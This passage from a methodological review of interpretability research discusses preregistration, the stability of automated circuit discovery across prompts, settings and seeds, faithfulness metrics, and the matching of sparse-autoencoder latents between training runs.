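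Bugaud's pipeline has three stages: predict, intervene, and validate. The researcher first derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism and registers it before generating the test data. They then intervene on the mechanism, for example by editing weights, with controls and several intervention strengths. Finally, they freeze every setting and check whether the claim holds under new conditions.

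The mechanism was a set of dimensions in the networks' internal state that do not respond to the input. On 300 newly trained networks, the blind prediction ranked a positive case above a negative one 97% of the time. At a cut-off registered in advance, 97.8% of the cases it flagged were correct, and it found 92.0% of all positive cases. All 393 interventions broke the mechanism as predicted, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. For claims about networks of this kind, Bugaud's sample size is therefore 300, whereas most circuit studies have a sample size of one.

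Readers need to know about the 13 rejected hypotheses to judge the two that survived. If all 15 had been false and each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, there would still have been a 17% chance of two or more passing. Here the later stages make luck an unlikely explanation.

Li and Sreedhar's models learn that "Sue cried because" should continue with "she". One of them got 94% of the test items right by step 925 of training and almost none by step 3,500. The researchers predicted that whether a model keeps a rule depends on how often the training text supports it, and all four of their main predictions about this held. Removing that support eliminated the rule, as they had also predicted.

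Adding support back did not revive the rule, even at three times the density that sustains it elsewhere. This was one of the study's seven falsifiers, results that the researchers had agreed in advance would refute a claim, and one other also occurred. Both predictions from their theory of exactly how much support a rule needs also failed, and a prediction about a public model missed by 0.008. Without preregistration, the researchers could have left out the theory and reported the 0.008 miss as a match.

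The "unscoreable" verdicts came from validity checks that the researchers had also preregistered. In one experiment they weakened the evidence for the rule, and the rule disappeared in all three training runs, as predicted. But the edit also damaged unrelated abilities in two of the runs, so the researchers marked the result unscoreable instead of counting it as a success. Such checks can also protect a claim from refutation. The condition that would have falsified one claim was not met, partly because only one run in three produced a valid internal measurement. This is much weaker support than passing a test that could have refuted the claim.

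Of the 34 predictions that Li and Sreedhar could score, 65% passed. Those passes mostly concern behaviour and one internal measurement, the model's preference for "she" over "he". Li and Sreedhar also found that a single head in the last layer carries most of this preference in runs where the rule survives. This is their finding closest to a circuit, but they did the analysis after they knew the registered results, and they label it exploratory.

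Agarwal and colleagues studied solutions in which a model wrote one wrong sign and did the rest of the arithmetic correctly. In all five models, the sign was usually decided in the last quarter of the layers. The researchers then subtracted a "minus" direction from the activations at a few fixed late layers to see whether the sign changed. For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, they predicted that the subtraction would flip at most 10% of the errors, even though the decision was easy to locate. It flipped 6 of 145 (4%). Because the researchers predicted this null result, it is more informative and harder to dismiss as an experiment that was expected to work.

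The plan also stopped the researchers from choosing the layer after seeing the results. For Qwen 2.5 72B, they had predicted that plus and minus cases would separate in a particular order at layers 75 and 78. The order was reversed at those layers and matched the prediction only at layer 79, so they recorded a miss. Without the plan, they could have reported layer 79 as the place where the signs separate.

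The headline score of 23 out of 29 includes one passed steering test on Llama 3.3 that the researchers added after the freeze and labelled exploratory, so the confirmatory score is 22 out of 28. Some similar results also got different labels in different models. For both Phi-4 and Mistral Small, the first prediction held on one task and narrowly missed on the other, but this counted as a pass for Phi-4, under a pooling rule in its plan, and as a near-miss for Mistral Small. A reversed order counted as a miss for Qwen and a near-miss for Gemma 3.

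The Gemma case is more serious because the paper gives two conflicting accounts of which layers the researchers froze. The preregistration appendix lists layers 55 and 58, and explains that the held-out data later pointed to 58 and 60. The main text and the steering appendix describe 58 and 60 as the frozen pair. Readers need the original plan to tell which account is right, so it needs to be public.

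*Verdicts of "not shown".* In one common test of a latent's description, a language model reads the description and a text with some words marked, and judges whether the marked words fit. Chen found that a rule that only counts the marks, and never reads the description, scores 0.969 where chance is 0.5. The language models scored 0.838. (The rule needs to know how many marks the negative examples carry.)

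Under Chen's decision rules, the results did not justify concluding that flaws like this have distorted published comparisons. One test compared the mark-counting rule's scores on two SAEs whose published scores differ by 0.03. The rule's scores differed by 0.028, with a 95% interval of 0.015 to 0.041. Many papers would have reported a difference because the interval excludes zero, but Chen had required a difference of at least 0.03 and recorded the result as "not resolved".

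Another test asked whether a related flaw, the position of the key word in the text, changes how latents rank against each other. The result was "ranking harm not shown". Chen then planted a position cue in real data to check whether the test would detect harm, and it detected none in 200 trials. The planted cue had raised the scores but hardly changed their order, so there was little harm to detect. Registration kept Chen from overstating the result, but the test's ability to detect real harm remains unknown.

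Chen also used a preregistered test to confirm an exploratory finding. After seeing the data, Chen devised a second rule that doesn't require the number of marks in advance, and it scored 0.905 on 500 latents. Chen then froze the rule and registered a test on 500 other latents, where the rule scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844.

Failed predictions can be productive too. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026), a study of recurrent networks that track a changing state, reports a registered prediction that the networks' solution would run through a particular input pathway. The result met the researchers' own criterion for abandoning that idea. In 18 of 20 training runs, switching the pathway off restored exact performance on longer sequences, so the pathway had been obstructing the correct solution.

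Pass rates are hard to compare between studies because researchers set their own thresholds. Agarwal and colleagues required steering to flip at least 5% of Gemma's errors, and it flipped 27%. They required at least 60% of Qwen's errors to be decided late, and 61.2% were. One remedy is to record how confident the researcher is in each prediction, so that readers can see whether the researcher was surprised. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merging models, did this for 14 predictions, of which 7 held, 4 failed and 3 had split results.

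### Objections

Vaccaro sees the ease of running experiments on language models as a reason to preregister them. The cost of recruiting people limits how many versions of a psychology experiment anyone can try, whereas another run on a language model takes seconds and costs pennies, and the discarded versions don't appear in the paper. Vaccaro's template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models the researcher tried before registering. A sceptic may instead see no need for a plan, because a patching run can take minutes and is easy to repeat on new sentences.

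The sceptic is right that fresh sentences are the main protection against lucky findings. But because these experiments are easy to run, a researcher can quietly run the "confirming" experiment first and then register whatever it found. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of models of fluid flow, used code that blocked access to the test data until the researchers had committed the plan. That guards more against accidents than against cheating. A stronger safeguard is to test on something that doesn't exist when the plan is frozen. A researcher could generate the confirming sentences from a random number that someone else publishes later, or wait for a new model. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) mention a study that used the first eligible model released after its plan, which they consider a stricter standard than their own.

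Critics also worry that registration discourages open-ended work, which would do serious harm in a field that still finds many of its hypotheses by browsing. However, the plan binds only the confirming run. Chen published exploratory results beside the registered ones, as did Li and Sreedhar. Registration can also require more computing. Li and Sreedhar trained 18 models for a later replication and have not looked at them. Training those models took about 8 of their 36 GPU-hours of training.

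Under strict preregistration rules, a clerical slip can prevent a whole study from counting as confirmation. Xu and Chen ran four preregistered studies of the prompts and settings around language models. In the fourth, they failed to record digital fingerprints of the prompts before the first replication run, so they downgraded all of that study's results to descriptive. The data are still available for others to use.

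Many of these plans are commits in git, a program that stores dated snapshots of files, but the date comes from the researcher's own computer and the researcher can rewrite it. Publishing a file's hash, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, can show that nobody has changed the file but not when the researchers froze it, as *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) points out. In that study the test prices were already public, so readers have to trust the researchers' records that they had not looked at them.

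A public registry is an easy fix, and Xu and Chen used one, the Open Science Framework, for their fourth study. A public repository also helps if outsiders can see the plan before the experiment runs. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of SAE directions in Gemma, has a full public version history that includes the one revision to its plan. Chen intends to release the registration files on publication, so for now readers can't check them. Even a perfect timestamp can't prove that the researcher hadn't seen the data before writing the plan.

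Researchers can register ten studies and publish only the two that worked. A public registry, unlike a private repository, at least lets others count the eight unpublished studies. Registered reports deal with the problem more directly, because the journal accepts the study before anyone knows the result. For work that never becomes a paper, Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers can post replications and partial results.

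Preregistering a poor test doesn't improve it, and may commit researchers to using it. Li and Sreedhar tested their theory of how much support a rule needs with a program that counted supporting examples in the training text. The program recognised only names that the model stores as a single token. On web text it found no examples for girls' names, so the registered test could not detect some of the support it was meant to measure. A different way of counting fits the results better, but the researchers chose it afterwards and will have to test it on the 18 sealed models.

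Chen had a similar problem with a small network trained to predict where latents activate. Chen preregistered that keeping at least half its score with a blank description would indicate that the network used a shortcut. It kept 12%, so the verdict was "not shown". But this was a poor test because the training data included no blank descriptions. A copy trained without any descriptions reached 83% of the full network's score, so most of the score was achievable without them.

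Xu and Chen began their project after finding that a program had been sending the model the correct answers. The same fault had made an earlier improvement hold up on new data. A preregistered replication through the same program would also have passed. Pilot runs with known answers, planted effects and null baselines can catch such faults, and are best done before the predictions are frozen.

### Does the date of a prediction matter?

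There is also a philosophical disagreement about why preregistration should make evidence stronger. The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that a claim has passed a severe test if it would probably have failed the test had it been false. By that standard, it matters how the researcher arrived at the result. Searching 864 comparisons will almost always turn up an impressive head, even if no head matters, so the search is not a severe test. By contrast, in the invented plan above, a head whose true score was only 0.10 would pass prediction A about 2.5% of the time. The psychologist Daniël Lakens defends preregistration because it lets readers judge how severe a test was.

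Mark Rubin, also a psychologist, disputed this defence in 2025. He argued first that it depends on Mayo's idea of severity. On Karl Popper's older view, a test is severe if the theory predicts something that would be unlikely without it. Readers can judge that from the theory, the evidence and background knowledge, without knowing when anyone wrote the prediction down. Rubin also argued that the defence has a problem even on Mayo's view, because many preregistered studies allow deviations. If researchers may adjust the analysis in response to the data, the false-alarm rate is unknown again, and readers can no longer tell how severe the test was.

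The first argument has limited force for most circuit research. A researcher predicts that head 6 of layer 8 will score above 0.10 because they have already seen it score 0.18, not because a theory implies it, so much of what a reader needs to know is how the researcher arrived at the prediction. The argument is stronger where a theory makes a surprising and specific prediction, but interpretability has few such theories.

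Rubin's second argument matters more in practice. It applies to decisions made after the results are in, but not to changes made before researchers see the confirming data, such as Li and Sreedhar's dated amendments. Li and Sreedhar predicted that unrelated abilities would stay "within noise", but they chose a tolerance of 0.05 only when they scored the prediction. The scores ranged from 0.98 to 1.00, so any sensible tolerance would have given the same result, but in a closer case the choice could have decided the outcome.

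### Who reviews the plans

Reviewers for the NeurIPS workshops judged plans before there were results, whereas Li and Sreedhar, Agarwal and colleagues, and Chen froze their plan files themselves. In 2026 Vaccaro was still calling on conferences, journals and funders to make preregistration standard for experiments with AI agents. Bugaud has released the three-stage pipeline as a checklist for interpretability submissions, which a conference could adopt. Outside review before the freeze can improve a plan, which a timestamp can't do. A reviewer who asked how Li and Sreedhar's program handled names longer than one token could have kept them from testing their theory in a way that couldn't detect half of the evidence.

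## Rerunning circuit discovery on new prompts and settings

Researchers can find out whether a circuit search would return a different circuit on other prompts only by running it again on those prompts. They can't learn this from a preregistered plan, which fixes how they will search. Automatic methods make reruns practical because a program can repeat the whole procedure hundreds of times.

### From scores to a circuit

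Most automatic methods score edges, the connections that carry one component's output to the input of a later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges linking its input, 144 attention heads, 12 MLP blocks (which process each position in the text separately) and final logits.

Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as statistical estimation. It starts from a patching score for one edge e on one pair of prompts,

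S(e) = Y(original, with e patched) − Y(original),

where Y is a measurement such as the logit difference, and the patch comes from the counterfactual input. If the Mary-and-John sentence has a logit difference of 3.0 and patching an edge lowers it to 2.4, the edge scores −0.6. The researcher averages each edge's scores over a dataset to estimate its true average, and a selection rule turns these estimates into a circuit. A common rule keeps a chosen number of edges with the largest absolute averages, then drops any that lead nowhere.

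A tiny change in scores can change which circuit the selection rule returns. Suppose the rule must choose between two edges for the last place in the circuit. Their true average scores are 0.101 and 0.099, and each edge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error of each average is 0.01. If the two errors are independent, the rule selects the weaker edge 44% of the time with 100 prompts and 8% of the time with 10,000.

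Exact patching is too slow for this. Scoring every edge of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs would take about 65 million runs of the model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) needs only two ordinary runs per pair and one backward pass, a calculation that gives the gradient for every edge at once. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes. EAP multiplies it by the difference in activation between the two prompts:

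S(e) ≈ (counterfactual activation − original activation) × gradient.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates the model's response as linear. Suppose an edge's activation is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt, and the logit difference rises by 3 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, then levels off. Patching the edge would lower the logit difference by 3, but EAP gives the edge a score of 0 because the gradient at 2 is 0.

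EAP-IG ("IG" for "integrated gradients") averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Here the gradient is 3 at half the points and 0 at the other half, so the average is 1.5. The estimate is (0 − 2) × 1.5 = −3, the correct value.

EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient, which gives the right effect when the activation moves in even steps. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that activations often don't. Suppose an activation rises by 0.2 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 5, and by 1.8 in the second half, where it is 1. The true effect is 0.2 × 5 + 1.8 × 1 = 2.8, but EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 2 by the average gradient of 3 and gets 6. Wu et al.'s method, CEAP, weights each gradient by the change in activation over that step. They ran both methods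 on four separate sets of 1,000 prompts for each task. CEAP's circuits generally overlapped across sets at least as much as EAP-IG's, with similar faithfulness, so part of the instability comes from the approximation, and a more accurate calculation can reduce it.

### How much circuits change on new prompts

Méloux and colleagues first measured how much an edge's score varies across prompts, using the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. In GPT-2 small, the CV was often near 0.5 for exact scores and above 1 for EAP.

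These figures are less serious than they sound because they describe single prompts, while a circuit depends on averages over many prompts. If an edge has a CV of 1, its average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. An edge that does almost nothing can also have a very high CV because its mean is close to zero, but no one would put it in a circuit. The variation matters most for edges near the cut-off, where a 10% error is enough to change their order.

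The main experiment measured the circuits themselves, using EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B (a small model from Meta) and the version of Llama trained to follow instructions. The tasks were indirect object identification, choosing a verb that agrees with a singular or plural noun, and completing a range of years with a later year ("greater-than"). For each combination of model and task, the researchers drew 100 bootstrap datasets and searched for a circuit with each. They also tried new datasets from the same source and paraphrases of the prompts.

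The comparison between circuits uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It runs from 0 for no shared edges to 1 for identical circuits. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

| Task and model | Overlap: bootstrap | Overlap: new data | Overlap: paraphrases | Error: bootstrap | Error: new data |
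|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Indirect object, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 | 0.06 |
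| Verb agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Verb agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The mean overlap is 0.561 for bootstrap datasets, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. The paraphrase mean excludes verb agreement, because the researchers did not paraphrase those short prompts. For the five rows that have all three figures, the means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, respectively.

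Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed circuits more than new prompts did. Repetition may be part of the reason, since a bootstrap dataset contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts in the original (the chance of never drawing a given prompt is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%). But repetition can't explain much when the scores are plain averages, because two bootstrap averages differ from each other about as much as the averages of two fresh datasets of the same size.

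On indirect object identification, Llama's circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment and 15% in the experiment with new data. Resampling alone should not quadruple the error, so something else probably differed between the experiments, perhaps the size of the datasets or circuits. The 0.561 is therefore a poor guide to the effect of resampling.

### What a Jaccard index of 0.8 requires

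Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. They stress that the number is tentative. Of the eight bootstrap results in the table, only GPT-2 small on verb agreement passes, and that circuit has a single edge.

The index drops sharply when a small circuit changes by even one edge. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges score 5/7, or 0.71. A six-edge circuit that never changes by more than one edge would therefore fall below the 0.8 threshold on average unless at least 30% of the pairs were identical. In general, two circuits of equal size must share about 89% of their edges to reach 0.8.

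Circuits of different sizes can have a low overlap index even when the larger contains the smaller. In one comparison on Llama 3.2 1B, a circuit of 7 edges and another of 448 had an index of 0.016. Given those sizes, this means the larger circuit contained all seven edges of the smaller one.

The overlap expected by chance also depends on circuit size, which a fixed threshold doesn't account for. Two random circuits of 200 edges each in GPT-2 small would score about 0.003, while two that each keep 31% of a model's edges would score about 0.18.

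A stable circuit can also be wrong. Llama's verb-agreement circuits reached an index of 0.80 on new datasets but disagreed with the full model on 77% of prompts. The search kept returning similar edges that did not reproduce the behaviour. Researchers who report the index therefore need to also report the circuit's size and error. A list of how often each edge appeared is more informative than a pass-or-fail result.

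### Changing the settings

The same problems affect comparisons between settings. On Llama Instruct, Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the search, varying the gradient method, the replacement activations, and whether they used a mean or a median. They compared each circuit with the most central of the seven. On indirect object identification, the lowest overlap was 0.071, between a nine-edge circuit and a six-edge circuit that shared one edge. But each of the seven circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so none of them explained the behaviour.

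The results on GPT-2 small are better evidence that settings matter. Two versions of the search returned circuits of 5 and 20 edges for the same task, with errors of 10% and 11%, and the circuits again had one edge in common. Either circuit would have looked acceptable in a paper, and a reader would have had no reason to suspect the other existed.

The search is still far from random. Varying several settings at once on the greater-than task produced 330 circuits, which included only 464 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. About half of those 464 appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and a handful appeared in more than 80%. The most common edge, from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 92%. A small set of edges seems to be stable, while a much larger set changes from circuit to circuit. An index that counts every edge equally can't show this difference.

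Another experiment made the counterfactual by adding random noise to each word's embedding, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2. The strength changes what the experiment measures, from which edges respond to a slight disturbance when the noise is weak to which edges matter when the words are unrecognisable, so researchers need to report it with any claim about the circuit.

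Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied more settings in a preregistered study of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. The study combined different search objectives, replacement activations, counterfactuals, metrics, size rules, prompt formats and samples of prompts, all taken from published code. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges.

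That 4% reflects differences in circuit size as well as disagreement. The circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, and a third of them had 10. A 10-edge circuit can't score above 0.05 against a 200-edge one, even if the larger circuit contains all 10 edges. Mahale's comparison of conclusions is more useful. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late layers. Among circuits of the same size, pairs disagreed about the location 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The method's circuits therefore agree more often than random ones, but a researcher who chose different reasonable settings could still publish a contradictory account of where the behaviour is located.

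The metric influenced these conclusions most. Mahale measured how often two circuits led to different descriptions, covering both size and location. The rate was 73%, and it fell to 59% when both circuits used the same metric. Using the same sample of prompts lowered it by only 0.1 percentage points. In this grid, at least, rerunning the search on new prompts would have revealed very little of the uncertainty.

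### Prompts that use different circuits

Averaging over a dataset assumes that one circuit handles all of it. Wu and colleagues tested this by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written from several templates. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. Wu and colleagues found that circuits depended on the template in two models and all three tasks.

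*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result without patching. Its method traces which earlier components caused each attention head to attend where it did. On indirect object identification, the circuits for single prompts formed clear clusters. In GPT-2 small the clusters depended on the order of the names, and in Pythia 160M on smaller changes in wording. The same head could also receive different information in different clusters, so two circuits could share all their heads without those heads doing the same thing in both.

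Some of the apparent instability may therefore be real variation between prompts. When a dataset mixes two prompt formats, the average circuit depends on the proportions of each, and every bootstrap resample changes those proportions slightly. The remedy is to search for a circuit in each template separately before averaging. Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase it in endless ways.

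This is hard to reconcile with the overlap of 0.80 for paraphrases in the earlier table. But the two studies measured different things, and averaging over a dataset removes much of the noise in single-prompt circuits. Méloux and colleagues also had no paraphrases for verb agreement, the task Wu and colleagues use to illustrate the split. Neither result establishes whether the different edges perform different functions.

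### Different circuits with similar accuracy

Makou and colleagues provide the main argument against reading too much into low overlap between circuits. They used a copying task on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model reads five random words, then a sixth, then ten more, then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. The researchers took the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training text, plus a control mixture. They drew three datasets for each of these five conditions and searched for circuits in each model with ACDC, which removes edges one at a time when patching them barely changes the output. This produced 75 circuits.

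Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the overlaps were 0.385 and 0.366, and the interval for the difference excludes zero. Someone who compared only the edges could have concluded that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

The circuits' accuracy did not support that, since a circuit on average did only about two or three percentage points worse on other bands than on its own. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the edges found in all five and the full circuit. The researchers call the mismatch between edges and behaviour "phantom specialization".

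A null result like this needs evidence that the test could have found a difference. The researchers trained small models on a task with two rules, where the first word determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six models, disabling the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not recall from the table, while disabling the MLP blocks impaired recall but not copying. The same procedure found different circuits for the two rules, with an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

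For the word-frequency bands, the test had 80% power to detect an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It would probably have missed anything smaller, and it could not detect specialisation within a component or at particular positions in the text.

One test is weaker evidence than it looks that a band's own edges are not specialised. It added those edges to the core found in all five conditions, which in Pythia 1.4B raised accuracy by 76 points on that band and 73 on the others. But 76 points is the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, and the paper reports elsewhere that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. The test therefore seems to have included edges shared by two, three or four conditions, which would help in more than one.

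A small advantage on the circuit's own band was also statistically significant in all five models. The researchers attribute this advantage to their method of replacing excluded activations, because the advantage was no longer significant when they used average activations instead. In the three largest models, however, using averages raised the estimated advantage from 2–3 points to 5–7, and the result lost significance because it became noisier.

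Circuits sometimes transferred better in one direction than the other. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits found on rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits found on common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were larger, which may fully explain the difference. In a second study, on verb agreement, four of the five models showed the opposite pattern.

Mahale calls this work the strongest objection to the grid study, and answers that the grid's circuits were functionally unrelated, with agreement barely above chance (kappa 0.015). Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. The two results may be closer than they seem, because circuits that are each right 88% to 96% of the time, as these were, would agree on 79% to 92% of examples by chance alone. Makou and colleagues have good evidence that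 different sets of edges can be about equally accurate, but less evidence that those sets succeed and fail on the same prompts, which one would expect if they carried out an identical computation.

The circuits also differed. In the four larger models, Makou and colleagues used one search method with fixed settings, and every circuit it produced recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Many of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges.

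For some purposes the exact edges don't matter. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits of SAE latents to build directions for steering Gemma 2 2B. When the researchers resampled the examples for sycophancy, the two circuits had an overlap of 0.58, but the steering directions were nearly the same (cosine similarity 0.97). Each direction is an average over many latents, so it hardly depends on any one of them. There were only two samples, but the check is sensible because it measures the stability of the steering directions, which are what people will use.

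### Edge-level and source-level scores

A circuit's accuracy depends on which activations the researcher leaves unchanged when testing it. Suppose a head sends its output to 20 later components, and the circuit includes only one of those edges. In an edge-level test, that edge carries the head's normal output and the other 19 carry activations from the counterfactual. In a source-level test, all 20 carry the normal output because the head belongs to the circuit.

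Makou and colleagues compared edge-level and source-level accuracy on the edges that all five conditions shared. In Pythia 1.4B, accuracy was 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 points. The shared edges form an incomplete core, where the edges left out matter most, so these figures don't mean that published circuits are overrated by 85 points.

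Most circuit studies test whole components. That is reasonable for claiming that certain heads matter, but it doesn't support a diagram with arrows between components, because the test would give the same score if the researcher deleted most of the arrows and kept at least one from each head.

Researchers already had reasons to distrust faithfulness scores. In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (not the Miller who wrote about clustered standard errors) compared ways of disabling the parts of a model outside a circuit. As Mahale recounts, they found the scores highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices, and concluded that a score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit. Mahale used the software library from that work, as did Makou and colleagues.

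The formula can cause trouble as well. Faithfulness is often a ratio,

faithfulness = change in the circuit's output / change in the full model's output,

where each change is the difference between the original and the counterfactual. If the full model's logit difference changes by 6 and the circuit's by 5, faithfulness is 0.83. On a sentence where the full model's changes by only 0.1 and the circuit's by 0.4, it is 4. The second circuit is off by 0.3 logits and the first by 1, yet the second looks far worse. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores on single prompts mostly arise this way, on prompts where the full model's behaviour is weak. Dividing the average change for the circuit by the average change for the model avoids most of the problem.

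### Instability and non-identifiability

Instability is not proof of non-identifiability, where even unlimited data would not single out one circuit. Either problem can occur without the other.

Suppose GPT-2 small had two complete routes to "Mary" with exactly equal scores, and the program broke ties by taking the first one in its list. Every rerun would return the same circuit, with a Jaccard index of 1, and the other route would never appear. In contrast, the two edges from earlier, with true averages of 0.101 and 0.099, constantly swap places when the sample is 100 prompts. Yet the selection rule has a single right answer for them, which a large enough dataset would reveal.

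Méloux and colleagues claim only instability, not non-identifiability. The best evidence for non-identifiability comes from networks small enough to search exhaustively. Makou and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Méloux and others enumerated every candidate explanation of small networks trained on logical functions. They found many circuits that reproduced the network without error, and many valid interpretations of each circuit. Makou and colleagues think their own results show something similar in language models, since circuits with different edges performed about equally well. They leave open whether the model contains several independent routes. Testing this would require disabling several circuits separately and together.

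The causes of a low overlap call for different checks.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Too few prompts | Search again with ten times as many | Overlap rises |
| Errors in the gradient method | Patch the borderline edges exactly | The exact scores put them in a clear order |
| Mixed prompt formats | Search each template separately | Circuits agree within a template and differ between templates |
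| Settings that ask different questions | Fix the counterfactual and metric | Most of the disagreement disappears |
| Several equally good circuits | Test each circuit on the other's prompts, edge by edge | Accuracy stays high while overlap stays low |

More than one cause can apply at once. Only the first depends on sample size, so a narrow interval around a mean Jaccard index gives little information about the others.

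### Keeping the edges that recur

The simplest remedy is to run the search several times and keep the edges found in most runs. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs on separate datasets, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. One run was too few for Pythia 1.4B, where only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three of their runs on the same band. They report that combining runs raised accuracy by about five points. They attribute this gain to majority voting in the main text but to the union of the runs in a summary table. The union would contain more edges, so it might be expected to do better.

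The agreement threshold for keeping an edge should not be too strict. In Pythia 1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions reached only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, whereas the edges common to at least three recovered nearly all of it. Redundancy would produce this pattern. If a model has two interchangeable routes and each run keeps one at random, each route appears in about half the runs. A 90% threshold would discard both routes, and the resulting circuit would not work.

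*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) adds a guarantee to the voting. Its program deletes each prompt with a fixed probability, runs an ordinary search on the remaining prompts, and repeats this 1,000 times. With a threshold of 90%, it keeps an edge if the evidence shows that the edge would appear in more than 90% of such runs, and rejects it if the evidence shows that it would be absent from more than 90%. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the edge out of the circuit.

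The guarantee follows from the deletions. Suppose each run deletes 95% of the prompts and someone then changes nine prompts in the dataset. A run is affected only if it kept at least one of the nine, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The change can therefore lower an edge's rate of appearance by at most 37 points, from above 90% to above 53%. In general, the number of changes an edge can withstand is

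r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down,

where τ is the threshold and p the probability of deletion.

Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit would stay the same after r changes, but their proof shows only that an edge in the circuit would keep a majority of the votes, which rules out a switch from "in" to "out". The edge's share could still drop below 90%, and a new run of the procedure would then switch it from "in" to "abstain" and leave it out of the circuit.

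On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit used 12.9% of the model's edges to match the accuracy that ordinary EAP-IG reached with 30%. That is still about 4,200 edges, far too many to interpret one by one. Some of the language tests also used very high deletion rates. With 100 prompts and 99% deletion, a run keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs keep none, so the result may depend heavily on how the search handles an empty dataset.

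The paper reports an overlap of 0.973 for neurons in an image classifier, over 40 seeds of the procedure on the same images. Only the random deletions changed between seeds, so this figure measures something different from the 0.561 that Méloux and colleagues found. It shows that 1,000 deletions are enough to make the votes stable, but it does not measure stability on new data. A more relevant test repeated the search on different kinds of images, such as objects in unusual settings, and certified circuits generally overlapped more than uncertified ones. On images, certified circuits were also more accurate than a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs, so the stricter threshold had some benefit beyond averaging.

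A consensus circuit chosen by any voting rule leaves out the alternatives that the rule discards. Méloux and colleagues suggest describing a distribution over circuits instead of a single one, with the bootstrap circuits as a first approximation. A researcher could publish the share of runs in which each edge appeared, along with which edges appeared together. If two edges each appear in half the runs but never in the same run, they are probably substitutes. A reader could see this from the published list, whereas a consensus circuit would omit both edges.

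## Repeating training with new random seeds

Researchers can use new seeds to test whether an SAE retrained on the same model learns the same latents, or whether a retrained model develops the same mechanism. Passing one test is weak evidence about the other, because a latent could appear in every SAE trained on one GPT-2 small model and have no counterpart in a GPT-2 small model trained with a different seed.

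### Matching the latents of two SAEs

Latents have no natural order, so latent 500 in one SAE has nothing to do with latent 500 in another. Researchers pair them by direction, using the cosine similarity

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's running total, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within 0.1 of zero.

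Suppose two SAEs have three latents each, with these (invented) cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

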